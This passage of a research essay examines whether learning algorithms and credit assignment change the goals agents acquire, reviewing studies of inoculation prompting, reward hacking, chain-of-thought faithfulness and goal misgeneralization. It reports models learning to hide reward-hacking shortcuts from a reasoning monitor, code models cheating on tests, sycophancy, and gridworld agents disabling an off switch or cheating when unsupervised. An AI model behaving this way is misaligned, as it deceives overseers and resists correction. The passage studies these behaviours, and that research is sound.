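In a second paper, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tried the method on smaller models in four settings. In one, they trained Llama 3 8B to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which every review that mentioned ambience scored 3 or 4 and every other review scored lower. They then tested the model on reviews where the correlation was reversed. Telling the model during training, but not during testing, to give higher scores to reviews that mention ambience recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading correlation. Instructions that named the wrong feature, such as food or shoe size, worked much less well.

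In another setting, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model only on code that cheated on its tests. With two of the four inoculating instructions, the model wrote correct code more often after training than before. It had apparently learned from the cheating examples how to follow instructions and write valid code without adopting the cheating.

Instructions that made the untrained model misbehave more also tended to protect it better in training, with a correlation between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, the Qwen model, none of the instructions produced any cheating before training, but they still worked as inoculations. This is some evidence against the explanation based on surprise, but it doesn't rule it out, because an instruction could make cheating much more likely and still leave it too rare to appear in a sample.

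The wording of an instruction can matter a great deal. When Wichers and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which the user was always right, it learned to agree with users who were wrong. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced this tendency, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective.

Both papers used supervised fine-tuning, so neither involved reward. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) reported a similar result with reinforcement learning. Models that learned to exploit flaws in their reward went on to misbehave more broadly, unless the training framed the exploits as permitted. The exploits earned reward either way, so it mattered whether the model was breaking a rule when it was rewarded. This is probably the best evidence in language models that rewarding the same act can instil different dispositions.

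Azarbal has since used the technique from the perfect-labels experiment for the opposite purpose. In a method called recontextualization, a model writes answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, and training then reinforces those answers under a more permissive prompt. The aim is for the model to behave well even when the prompt allows misbehaviour.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

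In the experiments so far, the reasoning got credit because of the answer that followed it. Google has analysed a training run that penalised the reasoning itself, to estimate how such training changes a model.

The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). During training, words related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent, while features of the model's solutions that usually go with hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, the model talked about hacking roughly as often at the end as at the beginning.

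The 61 per cent drop is in vocabulary, and the number of shortcuts the model admitted to fell by less. If shortcuts rose by 26 per cent, as the telltale features did, then 100 shortcuts at the start would have become 126. The number the model mentioned would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. The model would still have mentioned most of its shortcuts, but all of the growth would have been in unmentioned ones. The penalty evidently didn't stop the model from taking shortcuts.

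For example, suppose a shortcut earns 1 and an honest attempt earns 0.5 on average. A grader subtracts 1 whenever it notices a shortcut, which it does 80 per cent of the time if the model's reasoning mentions the shortcut and 20 per cent of the time if it doesn't. An open shortcut, one mentioned in the reasoning, then earns 0.2 on average, and a silent one earns 0.8. A policy gradient will move the model away from open shortcuts but favour silent ones over honest attempts.

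Baum (2026) analyses such incentives in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* and argues that reward can favour motivated reasoning, which works towards a convenient conclusion, even when the reasoning is not scored directly.

Google's run was small and wasn't part of training any released model. The comparison run is decent evidence that the penalty caused the drop in hacking vocabulary, but weaker evidence about why shortcuts became more common. The drop in vocabulary also doesn't prove that the model was concealing anything. A model that has learned to avoid certain words may still compute the same things internally, or the shortcut may have become so habitual that it no longer needs written reasoning.

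### How feedback on answers spreads to reasoning

A grade can affect a model's reasoning even when the grader sees only the answer. In GRPO, the reasoning tokens get the same advantage as the answer tokens. An engineer could avoid this by computing the loss only on the answer's tokens, but the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so an update based on the answer can still change the reasoning.

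A model with three weights is enough to show this. Its score for using the phrase "special case" in its reasoning is a shared weight plus a weight for reasoning. Its score for using the phrase in an answer is the shared weight plus a weight for answers. All three weights start at 0, so applying a sigmoid to each score gives a probability of 0.5 in both places. The model uses the phrase in an answer and gets an advantage of −1. The engineer applies the gradient only to the answer.

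With a learning rate of 1, the shared weight and the answer weight each fall by 0.5, and the reasoning weight stays at 0. The phrase's score in answers is now −1, which gives a probability of 0.27. Its score in reasoning is −0.5, which gives 0.38. The phrase has become less common in the reasoning even though the reasoning received no feedback. If the phrase had been a sign of cheating, it would now be harder to tell from the reasoning whether the model cheats.

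How far feedback spreads between a model's reasoning and its answers depends on how much the two have in common. In a real network the overlap could be large, because a concept such as a wrong test is useful both for reasoning and for writing code. It could also be small if the network easily distinguishes the two tasks. Using separate networks for reasoning and answers would stop feedback from spreading through shared weights, but a reward for the final answer could still train the reasoning network if that network received any credit for it.

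Spread of this kind probably also explains why Iino and colleagues' mice at first responded to the wrong tones. Any rule that changes shared connections will have side effects, but those effects should differ between rules that credit different connections. These studies of language models all used backpropagation and varied the prompt, the answers or where the feedback was applied. They are therefore evidence about whether the allocation of credit matters, but not about whether a brain's rule would allocate it differently.

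### Thoughts the model doesn't write down

Shard theory concerns the computations inside a network, and written reasoning is an imperfect record of them. Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. The researchers think a hidden leaning towards one answer preceded the argument. The rate of such contradictions was as high as 13 per cent in models then in use, but far lower in those that reasoned at length, such as DeepSeek R1 (0.37 per cent) and Claude Sonnet 3.7 (0.04 per cent).

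Those low rates apply to one kind of inconsistency in models from 2025. More recent work at OpenAI suggests that written reasoning will become a worse record of what models are thinking. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied how well models solve problems without writing any reasoning, and how well they can control the reasoning they do write. Models that predicted text better in pretraining were better at reasoning without written steps, as were models with certain changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over what they wrote. Both abilities are only indirect measures of how much the written reasoning reveals.

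In the perfect-labels experiment, then, the network may have been representing the possibility of cheating even when its written reasoning was innocent, so removing every mention of the tests from the training text would not guarantee that the network wasn't representing it. To test the claim about internal computations, researchers would have to measure or alter the network's activity while it learns, keep the written reasoning and the answer the same, and see whether it later cheats more.

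## Do different learning algorithms acquire different goals from the same reward?

The experiments on written reasoning all used backpropagation, so a more direct test would be to train agents on the same reward with different algorithms and compare the goals they pursue. Several studies come close to this, mostly with small agents in mazes and grids.

### How to tell what an agent is after

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a game that gave a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and no other reward. During training, they always put the coin beside a wall at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

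An agent that ignores coins will still run into some by accident, so the researchers worked out how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would miss it. Their agents missed it less often than that, which suggests the coin influenced them at least a little.

An agent that runs to the end could have the goal of moving right or of reaching the wall. To find out which, the researchers let agents pass through the wall. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it kept going right.

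The critic's value estimates, by contrast, were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was visible, and they peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall. So the actor and the critic had learned to track different features from the same rewards and experience. They learn by different procedures, but they also have different roles, so the difference in procedure need not be the cause.

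Langosco and colleagues also offer a formal test of whether an agent has a goal. It compares how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal and if it were following an arbitrary policy. In a small grid, a path straight to the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while the path of an agent that got stuck had a probability of 0.07. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments, so most studies just count how often an agent reaches each object.

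### Same algorithm, different luck

Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. To find out why, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze (*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2023).

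The agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A yellow line is bright in both the red and green grids, so an agent can learn to find it through either. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents with PPO and changed only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the training levels. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but when the line was green, many chose the line and others still chose the gem. The researchers think the agents that still chose the gem had learned to look for red, which a green line doesn't contain.

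They then removed the background textures and trained 100 more agents. When offered a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, although many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between these lines accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in how agents chose between the yellow gem and a red line. Much of the apparent preference for colour over shape therefore came from an arbitrary choice between two grids of numbers.

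Most of the agents remained competent, so confusion doesn't explain these differences. A trained agent typically reached an object in about 4 steps, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random. Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line.

This makes comparisons between algorithms hard to trust when they use only a few agents. Suppose that under either of two algorithms, half the agents come to prefer red and half green. A researcher who trains one agent with each algorithm will find different preferences half the time, even though the algorithm makes no difference.

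### Two algorithms and an off switch

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) compared two established algorithms on the same tasks. A2C is an actor-critic method that uses a policy gradient. Rainbow is an improved version of DQN, which uses Q-learning and replays old experience. They trained each algorithm with 20 random seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs.

In one grid, the agent has to walk down a corridor to a goal worth 50 points, and it loses 1 point for every step. Halfway along, it has a 50 per cent chance of being stuck in place until the episode ends at step 100. The agent can prevent this by taking a longer route to step on a button first. A2C learned to use the button and Rainbow didn't.

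This difference depended directly on credit assignment. When the agent tries to go left and gets stopped, the program replaces its move with "up", which takes it nowhere. Rainbow left the button alone only after the researchers changed their code so that the bad outcome counted against "up", the move the agent made, instead of "left", the move it had chosen. Going left then still looks safe to the agent, so it has no reason to disable the switch.

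However, the two agents were not equally good at earning reward. If the direct route takes 8 steps and the detour to the button adds 4, an agent that uses the button earns 50 − 12 = 38. An agent that doesn't use it earns 50 − 8 = 42 if it gets through and −100 if it gets stopped, for an average of −29. So Rainbow's harmless behaviour also failed to maximise reward, and someone who thinks only reward matters could say that Rainbow hadn't found the best policy.

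In four other grids, both algorithms learned the same cheats. They took a forbidden short cut when no supervisor was present, and moved back and forth over one tile instead of finishing a boat race. They also pushed a box into a spot they couldn't move it back from, and put a bucket over their heads so that dry tomatoes looked watered. When the reward clearly favoured a cheat and nothing interfered with the agents' actions, the choice of algorithm made little difference.

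A2C and Rainbow also differ in how they explore, whether they replay experience and how they turn gradients into weight changes, so the study can't show which of these mattered. Leike and colleagues made one more controlled comparison by replacing Q-learning with Sarsa inside Rainbow. The Sarsa version avoided the whisky, which also appeared in Langlois and Everitt's tests, while the Q-learning version drank it and again earned less reward.

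### Same algorithm, different lessons

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) kept the network and PPO the same and changed how they chose the training levels. In one of their mazes, a mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, which is usually in the top left corner.

The standard method picks levels at random. If the cheese is away from the corner in 1 per cent of levels, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 of its average reward. Training that gets within 0.01 of the best possible average may therefore leave this habit in place.

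The alternative picks levels where the mouse's regret is high, meaning it earns much less reward than it could have. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is away from the corner, so it gets more and more practice on those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is close to the minimum also does nearly as well as possible on any new mixture of the same levels.

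Mice trained on random levels kept running to the corner until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10 per cent of levels. All the regret-based methods taught mice to seek the cheese when it was elsewhere in 1 per cent of levels, and some worked at much lower percentages. In a second maze, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, training on random levels worked once the cheese was off the dish in about 1 per cent of levels. Training for substantially longer lowered that threshold only slightly. Langosco and colleagues had prevented most failures in CoinRun by moving the coin in 2 per cent of levels, so the share of levels in which the goal must be away from its usual place varies from task to task.

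The regret-based methods can fail if their estimate of the best possible reward is poor. In a maze with keys and chests, one version based this estimate on the highest reward the agent had ever achieved. Agents rarely earned high rewards by chance on the levels that mattered, so the estimate was poor and the agent did worse than one trained on random levels.

The learning rule was the same in all these comparisons, yet the agents pursued different goals. A study comparing two learning rules therefore has to control what each agent experiences. Giving both agents the same levels isn't quite enough, because an agent that runs to the corner will see more of it than an agent that goes elsewhere.

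### Evolution strategies against GRPO

Evolution strategies and GRPO differ much more than most pairs of algorithms, because GRPO uses backpropagation while evolution strategies rely on random noise in the weights.

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* contains the comparison closest to a test of goals. The researchers used GRPO and evolution strategies to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to give short answers. The reward depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer, so short nonsense could score as well as a short answer. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced strings of meaningless symbols when there was little or no penalty for departing from the original model. Models trained with evolution strategies never did so in these tests, even without a penalty, and earned about as much reward.

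One proposed explanation is that evolution strategies optimise the average reward of many similar models, made by adding a little noise to the weights. Suppose a trick earns 1 with exactly the right weights but averages only 0.5 with noise, while plain short answers earn 0.9 without noise and 0.88 with it. GRPO would favour the trick, and evolution strategies would favour the plain answers. If this explanation is right, evolution strategies favour goals that survive small changes to the weights.

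The two methods also explored different answers, which could explain the result more simply than how they assign credit. GRPO samples words at random, so it can find a meaningless symbol that scores well by chance, whereas evolution strategies in this experiment always used each noisy model's most likely next word. The experiment also included only four runs of each setting.

Later studies don't agree on which method learns better. On Countdown, a task of combining given numbers to reach a target, *Evolution Strategies at Scale* reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 37.3 per cent with evolution strategies and at most 14.8 with GRPO. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports 53.0 with evolution strategies and 56.4 with GRPO for the same model and task. Since the ranking reversed, details such as tuning and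 software probably affect these scores at least as much as the choice of algorithm.

Abdi and colleagues also found that evolution strategies damaged the model's existing abilities. The Qwen model had nearly reached its best Countdown score after about 200 updates. With further training, its score on a common-sense test kept falling, to about 10 per cent below its peak, whereas that score stayed stable under GRPO.

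#### Where the changes go

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, compared how GRPO and evolution strategies change a model's weights. They used each method to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on four tasks in turn, and did not penalise GRPO for departing from the original model. After the first task, both versions scored about 75 per cent on it, but evolution strategies had moved the weights 87 times as far as GRPO had.

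Most of that movement was noise. Hoy and colleagues show that in directions that don't affect the reward, evolution strategies take a random walk, with a length given by:

distance² = (learning rate)² × number of weights × number of updates ÷ number of noisy copies

The experiment used a learning rate of 0.00075, 100 updates per task and 30 noisy copies. With 4 billion weights, the formula gives a distance of 86.6 after one task and 173.2 after four, and the measured distances were 87.3 and 173.0. A model that learned nothing from its rewards would have moved almost as far. The bag unit drifted in the same way under node perturbation.

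The drift had some effect on behaviour. Over the four tasks, evolution strategies lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test from 77.5 to 73.8 per cent, while GRPO raised it to 78.3. On an instruction-following test, evolution strategies raised the score from 79.7 to 81.9, while GRPO lowered it to 78.4. Relative to the change on the task being trained, evolution strategies also changed the model's answers on other tasks more than GRPO did, but the results varied so much between three seeds that the size of the difference is uncertain.

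Yet the two sets of weights were compatible, since models made by blending them worked about as well as either original, and sometimes better. But these tests all measured skills, and none gave the models a choice between two goals they might have learned.

### What GRPO favours without being asked

GRPO can also produce tendencies that the reward doesn't favour. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) pointed out that GRPO's original formula divides each answer's credit by its length. Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −0.25, but one has 100 tokens and the other 1,000. Each token in the short answer gets −0.0025 and each token in the long one gets −0.00025, so training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Among correct answers, the same division favours shorter ones.

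When Liu, Chen and colleagues removed this division, along with the division by the spread of rewards, wrong answers became shorter and accuracy stayed about the same. The reward did not depend on length. The comparison is well matched, and only credit assignment differed, but the effect was on a habit of style rather than on anything that was clearly a goal of the model.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen mathematics model with GRPO and rewarded its answers at random, so the rewards carried no information about whether the answers were correct. The model's score on a standard set of mathematics problems still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when they rewarded correct answers. The share of answers in which it wrote its reasoning as computer code also rose, from 65 per cent to over 90. Llama and OLMo models gained little or nothing from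 random rewards.

Shao, Li and colleagues attribute the Qwen model's gains from random rewards to a limit, used in both GRPO and PPO, on how far each token's probability can change in one round. With a limit of 20 per cent, a token that starts at 0.9 can fall to the lower limit of 0.72 but can't reach the upper limit of 1.08, because a probability can't exceed 1. The limit therefore blocks some decreases in that token's probability but no increases, so tokens that are already likely become more likely. On this account, random rewards strengthened a habit that already helped the model. The gains disappeared when the researchers removed the limit.

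Others doubt that the model learned much. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Wu and colleagues found signs that Qwen models had already seen many of the test problems. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards helped. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025) argued that several papers of this kind had underestimated how well the models did before training. Both objections concern the gain in accuracy and don't explain the increase in code, which random rewards couldn't have favoured by themselves.

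### Learning rules closer to the brain's

In an early study, *Beyond Accuracy*, Liu, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) compared backpropagation with learning rules that a brain might use. They trained recurrent networks, which keep a memory of earlier inputs, and compared their accuracy on training examples and new ones. Networks trained with the biologically plausible rules generalized worse, and their results varied more between runs. These networks also tended to settle on weights where small changes hurt performance more.

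This fits the idea that a learning rule can influence which of many solutions a network finds. But the networks learned from correct answers instead of rewards, and the new examples were of the same kind as the training examples. A network that generalizes badly may be less skilful rather than have different goals, and the experiment didn't separate the two. No published study seems to have trained some agents with a brain-like rule and others with backpropagation on the same correlated features, then tested which feature each agent preferred.

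### The mouse and the world model

One proposed experiment would at least compare two very different learners. It concerns the maze agent Turner's group studied, a mouse trained with PPO to find cheese in a 5-by-5 area at the top right of each maze. When the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse reached it in 69.1 per cent of mazes.

In a correction to *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the group concluded that the mouse had goals besides reaching the cheese and the corner, because some of its routes fitted neither goal. According to *cheese vector paper*, which announced their later work, the network pursues several goals depending on context, and eleven of its channels track where the cheese is.

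In *Behavioural Statistics for a Maze-Solving Agent*, Peli Grietzer and Turner looked for what decides the mouse's choice, using 5,239 mazes with a fork where one path led to the cheese and the other to the corner. Predictions based on three distances were right about whether the mouse got the cheese 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. The mouse got the cheese more often when the cheese was fewer steps from the fork, and when the cheese was closer to the corner in a straight line.

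The straight-line effect is hard to explain if the mouse gives the cheese and the corner fixed values and prefers whichever it can reach sooner, because then only the number of steps to each should matter. Grietzer and Turner think the mouse's interest in cheese grows when a maze resembles those in which cheese-seeking earned reward, as shard theory would suggest. They concede that their statistics aren't rigorous. They also describe a simpler possibility, in which the mouse gains something at every step from being near the corner and doesn't know that eating the cheese ends the game.

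In the comments, a reader suspected that the mouse was too weak a learner to reveal much and proposed training DreamerV3 on the same mazes. This algorithm, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), learns a model of its world and trains its actor and critic on experiences simulated with that model. The reader expected it to learn faster and to find the cheese in more than 69 per cent of the test mazes. They offered to bet at even odds that it would exceed 90 per cent, and gave it a 20 per cent chance of exceeding 99 per cent.

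One of the researchers agreed that it would learn faster but expected it to miss the cheese sometimes. The researcher would have been somewhat surprised by a result above 90 per cent and very surprised by one above 99 per cent. The researcher also denied that the mouse was weak, since it got the cheese in nearly every training maze, as did a network with a quarter as many channels in each layer. Nobody reported a result in that discussion, and nobody seems to have published one since.

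The reader has a reasonable case, because most squares in the corner area had no cheese and gave no reward during training. A system that learns to predict reward accurately should therefore associate reward with cheese. But PPO's critic had the same information, and in CoinRun it came to associate reward with the wall. Even a perfect score for DreamerV3 wouldn't show that credit assignment was the reason, because DreamerV3 also has a different network, has a memory and trains heavily on imagined experience.

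### An experiment that could settle it

The published comparisons each leave something uncontrolled.

| What differed | Reward | Training data | Network | Training score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C or Rainbow (Leike and colleagues) | Same, but rescaled for A2C | Same grids, different experience | Similar size, different outputs | Different with the off switch |
| Q-learning or Sarsa in Rainbow (Leike and colleagues) | Same | Same grid, different experience | Same | Different |
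| Random seed (Ramanauskas and Şimşek) | Same | Different levels of the same kind | Same | Similar for most agents |
| Choice of levels (Abdel Sadek and colleagues) | Same | Different by design | Same | Not comparable |
| Evolution strategies or GRPO, short answers (*Evolution Strategies at Scale*) | Same, plus a penalty in some GRPO runs | Same questions, different answers | Same | Similar |
| Evolution strategies or GRPO (Abdi and colleagues) | Same | Same questions, different answers | Same | Mostly similar, but 15.2 and 37.6 for Llama on Countdown |
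| Evolution strategies or GRPO (Hoy and colleagues) | Same | Same questions, different answers | Same | Similar |
| Dividing credit by length (Liu, Chen and colleagues) | Same | Same questions, different answers | Same | Similar |
| Random or accurate rewards (Shao, Li and colleagues) | Different by design | Same questions, different answers | Same | Similar gains in Qwen only |
| Backpropagation or brain-like rules (Liu, Ghosh and colleagues) | None, correct answers instead | Same tasks | Same | Compared with the score on new examples |

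A better experiment would use one small network and one reward, in a maze where two features, such as a coin and the end of the level, always occur together during training. Researchers would train copies of the network with backpropagation, node perturbation, feedback alignment, a simple three-factor rule and evolution strategies. For each random seed, all the copies would start from the same weights and train on the same levels in the same order.

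The copies would still act differently and so gather different experience. To account for this, the researchers could run the experiment twice. In the first version, each copy would learn from its own actions, as real learners do. In the second, all the copies would learn from the same recorded actions and rewards, with a correction for how likely each copy was to have taken those actions. If the copies' goals differed only in the first version, the difference would come at least partly from their different experience.

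The researchers should test each copy when it first reaches a set score, say 95 per cent of the possible reward, and again after much longer training. Some rules learn much more slowly than others, so stopping them all after the same number of updates would be unfair. The researchers should also try several step sizes for each rule.

During the test, the researchers would turn learning off and separate the features, for example by putting the coin on one side of the agent and the end of the level on the other, at various distances. Some levels would include an invisible coin, to measure how often agents touch one by accident. The researchers would also have to check that each agent could still find its way around, and avoid excluding runs just because they were unusual.

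The number of seeds needed depends on how big a difference the experiment is meant to detect. Suppose 50 per cent of agents trained with one rule prefer the coin, and 70 per cent of those trained with another. The standard formula for comparing two proportions gives about 93 agents per rule for an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified maze took about 40 minutes of computing per agent, so 93 agents would take about 62 hours. Slower rules would take longer, but a university laboratory could easily run the experiment.

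The experiment should also include a second set of networks in which prediction trains the lower layers first and reward then changes only the last layer. This would show whether the goals a network acquires depend more on its learning rule or on which parts of the network reward can change. Brains and language models differ in both.

If agents trained with different learning rules differed no more than agents trained with different seeds, the rule would have little effect on goals in this setting. If they differed more, even with the same recorded experience and equal scores, the rule would be the cause. The researchers could then continue training with the coin moved in 2 per cent of levels and see whether the difference disappeared.
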